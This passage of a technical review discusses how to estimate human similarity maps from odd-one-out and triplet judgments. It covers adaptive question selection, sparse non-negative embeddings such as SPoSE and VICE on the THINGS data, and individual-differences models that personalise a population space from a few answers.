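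The comparison with random triplets is also partly simulated. Wilber and colleagues could not afford to collect enough single comparisons, so they fitted a reference map to all the grid answers and used it to generate the answers to random triplets. These answers contained no human errors and agreed perfectly with the map used as the standard. Real answers would probably have done worse, making the grid's advantage larger.

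### Information per second

In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) divide the expected information from a question by the expected number of seconds a person takes to answer it, and choose the type of question with the highest rate. Their algorithm learns to separate positive words from negative ones, not to map similarities, but the trade-off between information and time is the same.

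The time estimates come from online participants who ranked lists of words from most negative to most positive, or picked the most positive word and labeled it. Picking from a list of m words took 4.01 + 0.63m seconds, and ranking the list took 4.41m − 0.32 seconds. The learning itself used simulated participants based on people's ratings of the words. The last column below is the seconds per question multiplied by the number of questions needed.

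| Question | Seconds | Questions to reach 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four words and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones begin | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

The algorithm chose the words adaptively in all three cases. Ranking cut the number of questions by 85% but the time by only 42%, which was slightly less time than picking one word saved. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues reduced the learning time by more than 57% by choosing the type of question with the highest predicted rate, which was ranking ten words. When people picked one word from a list, the best list length was three. The result depends on the interface, and with a different set of response times the best question was to pick one of two words. A researcher who plans to use rankings or grids should therefore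 time a few people on each format first.

### What chosen questions leave out

A map's accuracy on questions that were chosen using it doesn't reliably measure its quality. The rule selects questions whose answers are hard to predict from the map, so even a good map may get only slightly more than half of them right. The guarantees for random questions also don't apply to chosen ones. The researcher therefore needs to test the map on a separate set of random questions that plays no part in the selection.

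Random questions also protect against a map with too few dimensions. Suppose the jug and one of the two buckets are steel, and the other bucket is wooden. A person who cares about material would always match the jug with the steel bucket. On a map that contains only size, the two buckets are at the same point, so this question has no expected information and the rule never selects it. The missing dimension can stay hidden however many questions the rule selects, but a random sample will eventually include the question that reveals it.

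For a single person, a separate random test set could use up about half the time that adaptive selection saves. With 32 items in five dimensions, twice the baseline is 1,110 random questions, or about 55 minutes at three seconds each. If the 37% saving found with neckties, tiles and flags carried over, adaptive selection would cut about 20 minutes, but a random test set of 200 questions would add back ten. If all the questions are random, the researcher doesn't need a separate test set, because each answer can be used for fitting in some rounds and for testing in another.

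## Recovering nameable dimensions from pooled odd-one-out data

Even perfect distances don't determine a map's axes, because rotating the map changes the coordinates without changing the distances or the answers they predict. Researchers who want dimensions they can name usually assume that each dimension measures how much of some quality an object has, so no score is negative. They also usually assume that most objects have none of most qualities.

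### What the choices reveal

Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior*, built an algorithm on this assumption and called it sparse positive similarity embedding, or SPoSE. It calculates similarity from shared qualities instead of distances. If objects i and j have scores x_if and x_jf on dimension f, their similarity is the inner product

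$$S_{ij} = \sum_f x_{if}\,x_{jf}$$

A quality that either object lacks adds nothing to this sum. When a person sees i, j and k, the probability that they keep i and j together and reject k is

$$P(\{i,j\}) = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}$$

Suppose a map has one dimension for kitchen use and one for being a tool, with a bowl at (2, 0), a hammer at (0, 2) and a kitchen knife at (1, 1). The knife has a similarity of 2 to each of the others, and the bowl and the hammer have a similarity of 0 to each other. A person would reject the bowl 47% of the time, the hammer 47% and the knife 6%.

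A researcher can also work backwards, because the logarithm of the ratio of two such probabilities is the difference between two similarities. Here ln(0.468/0.063) is 2. Triplets that share objects link these differences, so unlimited answers would determine all the similarities between different objects, up to one unknown constant added to each. The answers never directly reveal an object's similarity to itself, since no question shows the same object twice, but with many objects and few dimensions, it can usually be worked out from the other similarities. For 1,854 objects, there are 1.7 million similarities between different objects, while a 66-dimensional map has only 122,364 coordinates.

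Because of the unknown number, different maps can fit the same answers. If we add 1 to every score in the example, the bowl moves to (3, 1), the hammer to (1, 3) and the knife to (2, 2). The similarities become 8, 8 and 6. Each has risen by 6, because the three objects' scores have the same total, so every answer keeps its probability. Rotating a map doesn't change its inner products, so a researcher who knows only the answers can't tell which of these two maps, or any rotation of them, is the right one.

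### How zeros fix the axes

On the original map, the bowl and the hammer lie on the axes. If we turn the map by 45 degrees, the hammer's score for kitchen use becomes −1.41. Every other turn or reflection also makes some score negative, unless it only swaps the two axes. Requiring non-negative scores therefore fixes these axes. On the second map, no object has a score of zero, and we can turn it by up to 18 degrees in either direction before any score becomes negative.

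SPoSE also penalizes the sum of all the scores, which is 6 on the first map and 12 on the second, so it would return the first. If a person really regards a bowl as slightly tool-like, as on the second map, SPoSE would still return the first, and no answer about these objects would reveal the mistake.

With three or more dimensions, the axes can be fixed even if no object lies on one. Mathematicians call one of the least demanding conditions for this "sufficiently scattered", and *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) gives a formal version. Picture each object in a three-dimensional map as an arrow from the origin. Non-negative scores confine the arrows to a corner with three walls, and on each wall one score is zero. The widest round cone that fits into this corner just touches all three walls. In d dimensions it contains the non-negative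 arrows x for which

$$x_1 + \dots + x_d \;\ge\; \sqrt{d-1}\;\lVert x\rVert$$

where ‖x‖ is the arrow's length. The objects' arrows, and the weighted sums we can make from them with non-negative weights, have to cover this cone. A second, milder requirement is that no rotation or reflection keeps every score non-negative, apart from reordering the axes. Six objects that score 3, 1 and 0 on the three dimensions, one for each possible order, meet both requirements.

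Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, link this kind of uniqueness to the meaningful parts that non-negative methods find in data, such as noses, ears and eyes in photographs of faces. But non-negativity alone is typically not enough. The sufficiently scattered condition requires some sparsity (*Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software*, 2024), and checking it takes specialized software. If a map fails the condition, some of its axes may still be unique (see *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, 2022).

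The uniqueness theorem assumes that the researcher knows the similarities exactly and has the right number of dimensions. It also can't establish that people's dimensions are sparse. Every object has a size, for example, so a person's size dimension might have no zeros. A dimension with two opposite ends, such as light and dark, may have to appear as two. The axes are then partly a product of the sparsity assumption, even if the map predicts the answers well and every axis has an obvious name.

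### Fitting the map with SPoSE

SPoSE looks for non-negative scores that minimize

$$-\sum_{\text{answers}} \ln P(\text{answer}) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i,f} x_{if}$$

The first part measures how badly the map fits the answers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on the scores. Zheng and colleagues fitted maps with different values of λ to 90% of the judgments and kept the value that best predicted the other 10%.

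Zheng and colleagues started with 90 dimensions. During fitting, many of these shrank until their average score was below 0.02, and the researchers discarded them, leaving 49. The penalty causes this shrinkage partly by merging similar dimensions. If two leaves each score 1 on "plant" and 1 on "green", those dimensions add 2 to the leaves' similarity and 2 to each leaf's penalty. A single merged dimension on which each leaf scores 1.41 adds the same similarity but only 1.41 to each leaf's penalty. Merging loses little accuracy as long as most plants are green and most green things are plants.

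The data were 1.45 million odd-one-out judgments of the 1,854 objects in the THINGS collection, or about 0.14% of all possible triplets. Each object had non-zero scores on between 3 and 29 dimensions, with a median of 14. Zheng and colleagues could predict most dimensions fairly well from properties that people had listed for many of the same objects (the median correlation was 0.58). One dimension corresponded to being an animal, others to being made of metal or wood, and another to being red.

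To test whether such a small sample was enough, they collected answers to every triplet among 48 objects from different categories. They then refitted the map without any judgment that contained two of those 48, so its predictions about any pair of them came only from comparisons with other objects. The refitted map predicted 59% of the answers, compared with 33% for guessing, and its predicted similarities correlated at 0.90 with the measured ones.

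The individual dimensions were less reproducible. Zheng and colleagues ran the algorithm 11 more times on the same answers, each time from a different random start, and got 47 to 50 dimensions per run. On average, only about 39 of these correlated at 0.8 or higher with a dimension from another run, so roughly a fifth of the dimensions depended on the random start.

### How VICE decides which dimensions to keep

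VICE uses the same choice rule but estimates a mean and a standard deviation for every score. It also replaces SPoSE's penalty, which charges as much for raising a score from 2 to 3 as from 0 to 1. Muttenthaler and colleagues noticed that SPoSE's scores didn't follow the distribution this penalty implies. Many were close to zero, and the rest spread over a wide range. VICE therefore assumes a mixture of two normal distributions, called a spike-and-slab prior:

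$$p(x) = \pi\,\mathcal{N}(x;\,0,\,\sigma_{\text{spike}}^2) + (1-\pi)\,\mathcal{N}(x;\,0,\,\sigma_{\text{slab}}^2)$$

The narrow spike covers objects to which a quality doesn't apply, and the wide slab covers the others. By default, π is 0.5 and the standard deviations are 0.25 for the spike and 1 for the slab.

VICE also uses the standard deviations to select which dimensions to keep. For each dimension, it counts the objects whose score is above zero with a probability of at least 95%, after a correction for testing many objects. Before this correction, an estimate of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2 would pass, at 99%, while an estimate of 0.2 with the same standard deviation would fail, at 84%. VICE removes any dimension with five or fewer such objects, so the map leaves out qualities that only a handful of objects share.

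Muttenthaler and colleagues ran both algorithms from 20 random starts on three datasets. The last two columns of the table give the share of dimensions that reappeared across runs with a correlation above 0.8.

| Items | Dimensions, VICE | Dimensions, SPoSE | Reproducible, VICE | Reproducible, SPoSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,854 objects | 44 | 52 | 87% | 81% |
| 2,372 adjectives | 21 | 22 | 77% | 72% |
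| 36 foods | 5 | 16 | 87% | 63% |

For the foods, the data included every possible triplet, and VICE and SPoSE predicted new answers almost equally well (69.3% and 69.8%), yet one found five dimensions and the other found 16. Prediction accuracy therefore can't settle how many dimensions people use. Agreement between random starts can't settle it either, because every run uses the same answers and the same prior.

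### Less data

Muttenthaler and colleagues also fitted both algorithms to 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the THINGS training data. With all the data, VICE and SPoSE predicted about equally well. With 5%, or roughly 70,000 judgments, SPoSE did only slightly better than guessing, while VICE did much better. With 10%, SPoSE's results varied widely with the random start and the subset of data used, while VICE's varied little. A prior has more influence when there are few judgments, so a more realistic prior helps most with small datasets.

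For 44 dimensions, 70,000 judgments are about 11% of the dn log n baseline. In the simulations described earlier, maps fitted to so few answers were useless. VICE may do better here because many random triplets can be answered using a few broad distinctions, such as animal or food. For a map with five dimensions, 70,000 judgments would equal the baseline.

This experiment tested prediction, but 70,000 judgments are probably too few to recover all 44 dimensions. Each object appears in only about 110 judgments, and most of these don't help with any particular fine distinction.

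### From 1.46 million judgments to 4.70 million

The THINGS project is the best test of how much data it takes to find dimensions. With 1.46 million judgments, SPoSE's predictions were already close to the noise ceiling, but the number of dimensions was still rising with more data. Hebart and colleagues used this growth to forecast how many judgments they would need.

They fitted four maps at each of 14 dataset sizes, from 100,000 to 1.4 million judgments, and calculated the average number of dimensions at each size. They then fitted a curve of the form

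$$a + b\,e^{-cx}$$

where x is the number of judgments, b is negative, and a is the level at which the curve flattens out. Their estimate of a was 67.5 dimensions, with a 95% confidence interval of 62 to 75. The curve predicted about 66.5 dimensions at 4.5 to 5 million judgments, so further data would add almost nothing.

Hebart and colleagues collected 5.5 million responses. At 10 cents for 20 judgments, the participants' pay would have come to about $27,600. They excluded about 15% of the responses, mostly from people who answered too fast or too repetitively, which left 4.70 million judgments, and they used 4.10 million of those for fitting. They ran SPoSE from 72 random starts and kept the most reproducible map, which had 66 dimensions.

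This is good evidence for the forecast, since Hebart and colleagues made it before collecting the new data. But the forecast was about what SPoSE would return, and part of the growth comes from how SPoSE works. If λ stays the same, the total loss from a poor fit grows with the number of answers, while the penalty on the scores doesn't. With more data, SPoSE can therefore lower its total loss by separating dimensions it had merged. For example, one dimension in the smaller dataset mixed plants with greenness, and it split in two in the larger one.

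The larger dataset barely changed overall accuracy but improved predictions within categories. Hebart and colleagues compared both maps with eight existing sets of similarity ratings for animals, foods, fruits, vegetables, furniture and vehicles. The map from the larger dataset predicted seven of the eight sets better, and the correlation rose by 0.04 on average. The ratings came from other tasks or other photographs, which probably lowered the correlations for both maps.

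A test on random triplets would barely show such an improvement. If 180 of the 1,854 objects were animals, only 0.09% of random triplets would contain three animals. The 4.10 million training judgments would include just 3,700 such triplets, fewer than the baseline of about 4,700 for 180 items in five dimensions. A researcher interested in how people distinguish animals would therefore do better to ask only about animals than to add millions of random questions about all the objects.

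| | Original dataset | Larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments used for fitting | 1.3 million | 4.1 million |
| Dimensions | 49 | 66 |
| Multiple of the dn log n baseline | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Accuracy on new judgments | 64.6% | 64.1% |

About twice the baseline was thus enough for predicting random triplets, and the number of dimensions levelled off at about 4.5 times.

### Whose dimensions they are

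The 12,340 participants gave an average of about 380 answers each. A person who gives 380 answers sees at most 1,140 of the 1,854 objects, so the dataset could not produce a map for any one person. The 66 dimensions describe a population space, a single map fitted to everyone's pooled answers.

A pooled map can contain a combination of dimensions that no individual uses. If half the participants judged only by material and the other half only by use, the map would probably have both dimensions, but it would underestimate how strongly each one influenced the people who used it. The noise ceilings discussed earlier suggest that such differences between people are common. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that the result depends on who takes part, since a chef may classify foods differently from other people.

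### Thirty-six dimensions of materials

Schmidt, Hebart and colleagues (2025), in *Core dimensions of human material perception*, applied SPoSE to 600 close-up photographs of 200 materials. They used anchored comparisons instead of odd-one-out judgments and adapted the choice rule to two possible answers. About 5,000 people gave 1.87 million answers, and the resulting map had 36 dimensions.

The shared map predicted 71.9% of new answers. Guessing would get 50%, and disagreement between people limits any shared map to 73.8%, so the map achieved 92% of the possible improvement over guessing. For any one image, five to nine dimensions were enough to keep 95% to 99% of its predictive performance, but the dimensions needed differed between images.

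To test whether the dimensions were nameable, Schmidt and colleagues showed 20 other people photographs that ranged from low to high on each dimension and asked them to label it. Their labels included "metallic", "grainy", "viscous" and "hot". The three most common labels for a dimension accounted for 81% of responses on average, but only 15% for the worst dimension. This agreement is evidence that most of the dimensions are meaningful to people, but a slightly rotated axis might well get the same label.

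The dimensions were also stable. Across 50 random starts, 34 of the 36 had an average correlation above 0.8 with their closest match. Schmidt and colleagues also removed 18% of the materials, which eliminated 45% of the triplets because they had to drop every triplet containing a removed material. The average correlation fell by only 0.07. Removing only metals and stones had a similar effect. But the study had more than 11 times the baseline for 600 images and 36 dimensions, and about eight times after the removal, so these results don't show how few answers would have been enough.

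The "mineral" dimension fits the sparsity assumption badly. Almost all of the images had a non-zero score on it, perhaps because the collection contains so many minerals. Since zeros fix the axes, the exact direction of "mineral" may be less certain than that of a sparse dimension such as "turquoise".

### Half as many dimensions from the same judgments

A newer method finds far fewer dimensions in the THINGS data. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, first reduce the judgments to one number per pair. If a pair appeared in m triplets and people kept it together in c of them, its similarity is

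$$s = \frac{c+1}{m+2}$$

In the THINGS data, m is about eight for a typical pair. A pair that people kept together four times out of eight gets a similarity of 0.5. The added 1 and 2 keep a pair with few judgments from getting an extreme value. The algorithm searches for non-negative scores whose inner products come as close as possible to these similarities, leaving out pairs that nobody judged.

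To choose the number of dimensions, Mahner and colleagues fit maps with different numbers of dimensions to a sparse selection of pairs, then test how well each map predicts the hidden similarities. Hiding only a few similarities at random could make maps with too many dimensions look better than they are, because in a table with few underlying dimensions the remaining entries may already determine the hidden ones.

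This procedure produced 35 dimensions from the 4.70 million judgments. The 35-dimensional map predicted 63.97% of new answers, compared with 64.12% for SPoSE's 66 dimensions. Its similarities for the set of 48 objects correlated at 0.90 with people's, which matches SPoSE's original result.

The other 31 dimensions are not necessarily spurious. A pair's similarity here is a proportion averaged over many third objects, which is different from SPoSE's inner products, so the two methods may need different numbers of dimensions. Averaging also discards which third object was present. Overall accuracy had also not reflected the growth from 49 dimensions to 66, so repeating the eight within-category comparisons with the 35-dimensional map would be more informative.

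A sensible name doesn't prove that a dimension is real. Mahner and colleagues warn that surplus dimensions can fit noise and still look meaningful. In their simulations with known dimensions, the method recovered the dimensions accurately when each item belonged to only a few. It did worse when the items' scores were spread over many overlapping dimensions, as expected from the theory of non-negative maps.

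The choice of method also changes how large the dataset is relative to the baseline. The 4.10 million training judgments are 4.5 times the baseline for a 66-dimensional map and 8.4 times the baseline for a 35-dimensional one.

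## Using a population's space to shorten one person's test

The dn log n baseline gives about 555 answers for mapping 32 items in five dimensions, which would take one person nearly half an hour. Most of those answers go towards locating the items. If other people's answers have already put the items in roughly the right places on a map, a new person's answers only have to show how that person differs from everyone else.

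### Counting the unknowns

A map from scratch has nd coordinates, or 160 for 32 items in five dimensions. Suppose instead that everyone shares one map and people differ only in how much each dimension matters to them. In 1970 J. Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang of Bell Laboratories built a method on this assumption and called it INDSCAL, for individual differences scaling. Person k has a weight w for each dimension m, and the squared distance between items i and j becomes

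$$D_{ij}^{(k)} = \sum_m w_{km}\,(x_{im} - x_{jm})^2$$

Nosofsky later used the same formula with a set of weights for each context. Once the researcher has the shared coordinates, a new person adds only d unknowns.

Carroll and Chang's more general method, IDIOSCAL, also lets people combine dimensions:

$$D_{ij}^{(k)} = (x_i - x_j)^{\top} C_k\,(x_i - x_j), \qquad C_k = A_k^{\top} A_k$$

Here A_k is a matrix that can stretch the shared map in any direction and rotate it. It has d² entries, but rotating a map doesn't change its distances, so similarity judgments depend on only d(d + 1)/2 numbers.

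A difference in weights alone can make two people disagree. In the earlier example of the mug, the bowl and the glass, someone who puts more weight on material finds the bowl closer to the mug, and someone who puts more weight on use finds the glass closer.

But weights can't describe every difference. Suppose the shared dimensions are size and heaviness, and a mug is at (0, 0). A stone jug, which is bigger and heavier than the mug, is at (1, 1), and a plastic jug, which is bigger and lighter, is at (1, −1). Whatever weights a person has, both jugs are equally far from the mug, so INDSCAL predicts a coin flip. Someone who cares about how dense things are would pick the stone jug. IDIOSCAL can describe this person with

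$$C_k = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

which makes the squared distances 1 and 3 and, under a logistic link, the probability of picking the stone jug 88%.

| Items | Dimensions | Map from scratch (nd) | Linear change (d²) | Weights only (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5 | 160 | 25 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,854 | 66 | 122,364 | 4,356 | 66 |

INDSCAL can also help with naming dimensions. Its weights stretch the map only along the axes, so if people's weights differ, rotating the axes makes the fit worse. Differences between people can therefore determine the orientation of the axes, which a single person's distances do not.

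The original methods needed a full table of dissimilarities from every person. *Jointly Learning Multiple Measures of Similarities from Triplet Comparisons* (2015) adapts the IDIOSCAL form to triplets, using one matrix per criterion of similarity instead of one per person. Fitting a separate map for each criterion would multiply the triplets needed by the number of criteria.

### Sharing the cost of the common part

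The shared map still has to be fitted. Fitting it to K people's judgments together involves nd + Kd unknowns, or d + nd/K per person. For 40 people, 32 items and five dimensions, that is nine unknowns per person, compared with 160 if each person's map is fitted separately.

Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, prove a saving of this kind for preferences. In their model, each user prefers whichever item lies closer to a personal ideal point, and all users measure closeness with the same matrix. In d dimensions, the matrix has d(d + 1)/2 unknowns and each ideal point has d. With ten dimensions, recovering them would take 65 measurements from a single user, but only 11 each from 55 users. These counts assume each measurement is an exact difference between two distances. Real choices carry less information, but the proofs for noisy choices show a similar saving.

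*Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (2024) shows that if every user makes fewer than d comparisons, it is generally impossible to learn anything about the shared metric, however many users there are. But if the items lie in low-dimensional subspaces, a few comparisons per user are enough to learn the metric one subspace at a time.

This limit doesn't carry over directly to triplet judgments, which involve no ideal point, but they have a similar problem. Suppose every participant answers one question, and the answers to each question split 60 to 40. The split could arise because each person is unsure or because people disagree with one another, and adding participants who also answer one question each won't show which. A researcher who wants to learn how people differ needs several answers from each person and a record of who gave them.

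### A face dataset that records who answered

Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *A View From Somewhere*, kept such a record. They collected 638,180 odd-one-out judgments of 4,921 photographs of faces from 1,645 people. Their model uses SPoSE's choice rule, but a neural network calculates each face's non-negative scores from the photograph, so the model can also place faces that nobody has judged. Each person a has a mask, a list of numbers m between 0 and 1, and the similarity of faces i and j for that person is

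$$S_{ij}^{(a)} = \sum_f m_{af}^2\, x_{if}\, x_{jf}$$

A mask value near zero removes a dimension from that person's judgments. This is INDSCAL's assumption applied to shared qualities instead of distances.

The version without masks had 22 dimensions, including age, gender, face shape and balding. Two others were smiling and neutral expressions, although the instructions were to ignore expression.

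Between 22 and 25 people judged each of 1,000 of the triplets. On average, 65.5% of them chose the most common answer, which is the noise ceiling for any model that ignores who is answering. The models with masks matched or exceeded this figure. Andrews and colleagues also tested the masks on 56 new faces. When they randomly reassigned the judgments to other participants, accuracy fell from 61.7% to 52.8%, so the masks describe individuals.

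That drop of nine points overstates the benefit of having a mask, because someone else's mask may remove the dimensions a person relies on, which can do more harm than having no mask. The fair comparison is with a model that is the same for everyone.

### Placing a newcomer with 20 answers

Andrews and colleagues fitted each mask to a participant already in the dataset, typically with a few hundred judgments. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) tested how well a model can predict newcomers from far fewer judgments. It reanalysed ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters in total.

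In Higashi's model, each item has a position in a shared eight-dimensional space, and each person has a position, z, given by only four numbers. One neural network calculates z from a person's answers, and another converts z into that person's weights. Training repeatedly splits each participant's answers at random, calculates z from one part, and adjusts both networks to better predict the other part. The networks learn from this which combinations of weights are common. The first network can then calculate z from a new person's answers without further fitting.

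Each new person therefore adds four unknowns, compared with eight weights in INDSCAL. Twenty odd-one-out judgments supply at most 32 bits, or about 17 if the person is as consistent as the THINGS participants. That could be enough to estimate four numbers roughly, but it is far too little for the 448 coordinates of 56 faces in eight dimensions.

Higashi compared four versions of the model, each more flexible than the one before.

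| Model | How people may differ |
|---|---|
| D0 | Not at all |
| D1 | Positive weights on the shared dimensions, as in INDSCAL |
| D2 | Any linear change of the shared dimensions, as in IDIOSCAL |
| D3 | As in D2, plus a personal offset for each item |

All tests used people who were not in the training data. If D1 predicts their judgments better than D0 does, and D2 predicts no better than D1, people appear to differ mainly in emphasis.

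Only four of the ten datasets contain similarity judgments, and all four concern faces. Two of these, the data from *A View From Somewhere* and FaceSim3D, consist of triplets. FaceSim3D covers 100 faces, shown either as still images or in three-dimensional motion. The table gives the accuracy on new triplets, where guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Faces judged | People | Triplets used per person | Without personal weights | With personal weights (D1) |
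|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 faces | 504 | 20 | 58.8% | 65.0% |
| 4,921 faces | 1,283 | 20 | 60.3% | 62.2% |
| 4,921 faces | 1,283 | 243 on average | 60.3% | 63.0% |
| FaceSim3D, still | 1,219 | 20 | 59.0% | 59.7% |
| FaceSim3D, moving | 1,053 | 20 | 59.9% | 60.9% |

In another test, Higashi estimated z from people's judgments in the large set and predicted their judgments of the 56 faces, which the model had never used. Personal weights raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.9%. For this test, the model calculated each face's position from general-purpose image features.

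The gain ranges from less than one percentage point to more than six. Higashi attributes the small gains on FaceSim3D to the dataset's homogeneity, since the photographs were taken under controlled conditions and 98% of the participants were White, which left people little to disagree about. It is less clear why the gain on the 4,921 faces was smaller. One possible reason is that the model used image features, which may place faces less precisely than judgments do, but it used the same kind of features for the 56 unseen faces and gained 5.5 points there.

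The other two similarity datasets come from experiments in which people arranged faces on a screen, placing those with similar personalities close together. In the experiment with White, Black and Asian faces, the correlation between predicted and actual distances rose from 0.295 with the population's average distances to 0.338 with personal weights. Predicting with someone else's z was less accurate than using the population's average distances, as expected from the reassigned masks.

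### When people differ in more than emphasis

D2 did no better than D1 on most of the face data. On the 56 faces it was almost a point less accurate, presumably because its extra flexibility fitted noise. For the arrangements of faces of several races, D2 added 0.002 to the correlation. Higashi also simulated participants who differed by linear changes, using the same trials and making them about as consistent as the real participants. D2 added 0.009 for the simulated participants, so the real ones probably didn't differ much in that way.

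The one exception among the similarity tasks was the arrangement experiment that used only White faces, where D1 gained nothing and D2 gained 0.018. People's arrangements in that experiment were so inconsistent that simulations couldn't show what the gain meant.

The other six datasets contain ratings, where the question is how much someone likes a thing or how funny it is. For these, the model predicts the rating of item i by person k as

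$$w(z_k)\cdot f_i + b(z_k)$$

where f is the item's position, w is a list of weights and b is an intercept. D1 keeps each weight on the same side of zero for everyone, so people can care more or less about a quality but can't disagree about which end is better. D2 allows that disagreement.

For artworks, D1 and D2 predicted people's ratings better than D0. With 100 ratings from each person, the correlation on further ratings was 0.43 for D0, 0.55 for D1 and 0.575 for D2. Higashi then estimated each person's weights directly from their own ratings. People differed most in how they felt about abstract and figurative art, and 28% of raters fell on the opposite side from the population on that direction. Preferences formed a continuous spread with a single peak, so these raters weren't a separate group.

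The direct check was necessary because D1 can imitate reversed preferences. If the shared space contains two copies of the same dimension with opposite signs, D1 can fit someone who likes abstract art by putting most of the weight on the second copy. It did this to some extent with the artworks. For faces, the direct check found almost no reversal. Of 2,501 people who rated attractiveness, 1.6% had weights pointing away from the population's overall, and none of 60 people who had each rated 5,500 faces did.

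The share of people with reversed preferences also depends on the group sampled. Among the original art raters, 9.6% had weights that overall pointed away from the population's. The share was 3.1% among 129 people, mostly university students in Japan and China, who rated some of the same artworks.

None of this shows that similarity spaces for art need reversals, because flipping an axis leaves every distance the same. Two people with opposite tastes may see the same difference between an abstract painting and a portrait, so they can give identical triplet judgments. In a similarity task, the extra freedom of D2 matters only for combining dimensions, as with the two jugs. The study has no similarity judgments of artworks, so whether weights are enough for them is an open question.

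### Personal weights on a neural network's features

A neural network can take the place of the population space. Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*, started with DreamSim, a network trained to match people's average judgments of image similarity. DreamSim describes each image with a list e of 1,792 numbers. They learned a list of weights w for each of eight people and calculated similarity as

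$$S_k(i,j) = \cos\left(w_k \odot e_i,\; w_k \odot e_j\right)$$

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and the cosine measures how closely the results point in the same direction.

The eight people belonged to a brain-scanning project, and each had spent up to 45 minutes arranging the same 100 photographs by similarity. Chong and colleagues fitted the weights to 80 of the photographs and tested them on pairs from the other 20. The average correlation with the person's own arrangement rose from 0.245 to 0.314, and the correlation rose for all eight.

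This method has more unknowns than building a map from scratch, which requires only 1,000 coordinates for 100 photographs in ten dimensions. It works because a penalty keeps every weight close to 1 unless the data support a change. The weights also apply to photographs the person has never arranged. Chong and colleagues used them to estimate each person's similarities for about 9,000 photographs, then adjusted models of the person's brain activity so that the predicted responses would reflect those similarities.

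Part of the gain may have come from adapting DreamSim to the arrangement task rather than to the person. Fitting the weights to the other seven people's arrangements would show how much. Some of the gain was specific to the person, though, because people with similar arrangements tended to get similar predictions.

Jain and colleagues (2017) show roughly how many judgments are needed to learn a metric when the items' features are known. A metric that depends on d combinations of p features has about dp unknowns. The number of triplets needed for prediction grows roughly in proportion to dp, and only logarithmically with the number of items. Assuming that only a few features matter doesn't reduce the requirement in the worst case. A five-dimensional metric on DreamSim's features would have nearly 9,000 unknowns, so a short test has to rely on strong assumptions about how people differ.

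### Whether 20 answers recover a space

Higashi's statement that the models "recovered a person's judgment space from 10–20 judgments" is true in the sense that 20 answers improve predictions for someone new. But nearly all the information in the personalised map about where the faces lie comes from other people. For the 56 faces, 20 judgments are about 1% of the dn log n baseline in eight dimensions, and a map fitted from scratch to so few answers would be useless.

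The 20 answers add six correct predictions in every hundred. Whether that is a lot depends on how consistently these people answer, which we don't know. In the earlier experiment with seven faces, people's previous answers predicted their next ones 77% of the time. If the same limit applied here, the 20 answers would have closed about a third of the gap between the shared model's accuracy and that limit. This is only a rough guide, because the faces and participants were different.

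A harder comparison uses the 1,000 triplets that many people answered. With z estimated from about 130 of a person's own judgments, Higashi's model predicted that person's answers correctly 64.2% of the time. The majority vote of about 23 other people was right 62.5% of the time, and the model without personal weights was right 60.9% of the time. Personal weights therefore capture something that the majority vote misses, but with about 130 judgments per person they beat it by only 1.7 percentage points.

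More answers from each person improved the predictions only slightly. On the 4,921 faces, going from 20 judgments to an average of 243 added less than one point. In the arrangement task, the correlation was 0.325 after five trials, 0.337 after 20 and 0.338 after 40. Each of those trials placed three to eight faces and supplied several distances at once, so 20 trials gave much more data than 20 triplets. A model with four unknowns per person needs few answers to estimate them, so its predictions soon level off, whether or not it has captured how the person sees the faces.

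The estimates of z are also only moderately stable. When Higashi estimated it twice from different trials in the same session, the two estimates had an intraclass correlation of 0.77, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When the second estimate came from a later day, the correlation fell to 0.49. Some of the difference is noise, but people may also shift their emphasis from one day to the next.

All of these results concern prediction. The evidence that the method recovers distances comes from simulated participants. The method estimated their true weights fairly well, but they differed from one another in exactly the way the model assumes. The shared axes are not necessarily nameable dimensions, because they can contain duplicates and overlap with one another. Restricting the arrangement model to non-negative positions, which might have made the axes easier to name, lowered the correlations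 by 0.02 to 0.03.

### What the shared dimensions leave out

Suppose a population space for faces contains only age and gender, but a new person judges photographs by their background. A photograph of a woman on a beach and one of a woman of the same age in an office are at the same point in this space, so no weights can separate them. The person's answers look like noise, but the model still returns weights for age and gender.

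Colón and Rogers found people like this. One of their three groups for faces judged mainly by location and time of day, and a shared map fitted only to the other two groups would probably have missed those features. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their method, since it can find only dimensions that vary among the photographs and matter to the people who judged them.

D3 gives each person an offset for every item, which seems designed to catch such cases. But a network calculates those offsets from z, the same four numbers that determine the weights, so two people with the same z get the same offsets. D3 can pick up an unusual way of judging only if people in the training data judged similarly. Its offsets also failed on unseen faces, as expected, because nothing in the training could have determined them. D3's failure is therefore weak evidence that people have no private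 dimensions.

Some results already suggest missing structure. For the arrangements of faces, Higashi also tried averaging the person's measured distances with the population's. This gave a correlation of 0.351, compared with 0.338 for D1, so the person's data contained information that the weights didn't capture. But averaging improved on the population's distances only for pairs the person had already arranged. The jokes provide clearer evidence. With 50 ratings from each person, a method that predicts directly from other people's ratings, without a map, improved the correlation by 0.10. The shared map improved it by less than 0.06 with eight dimensions and by only about 0.07 with 32.

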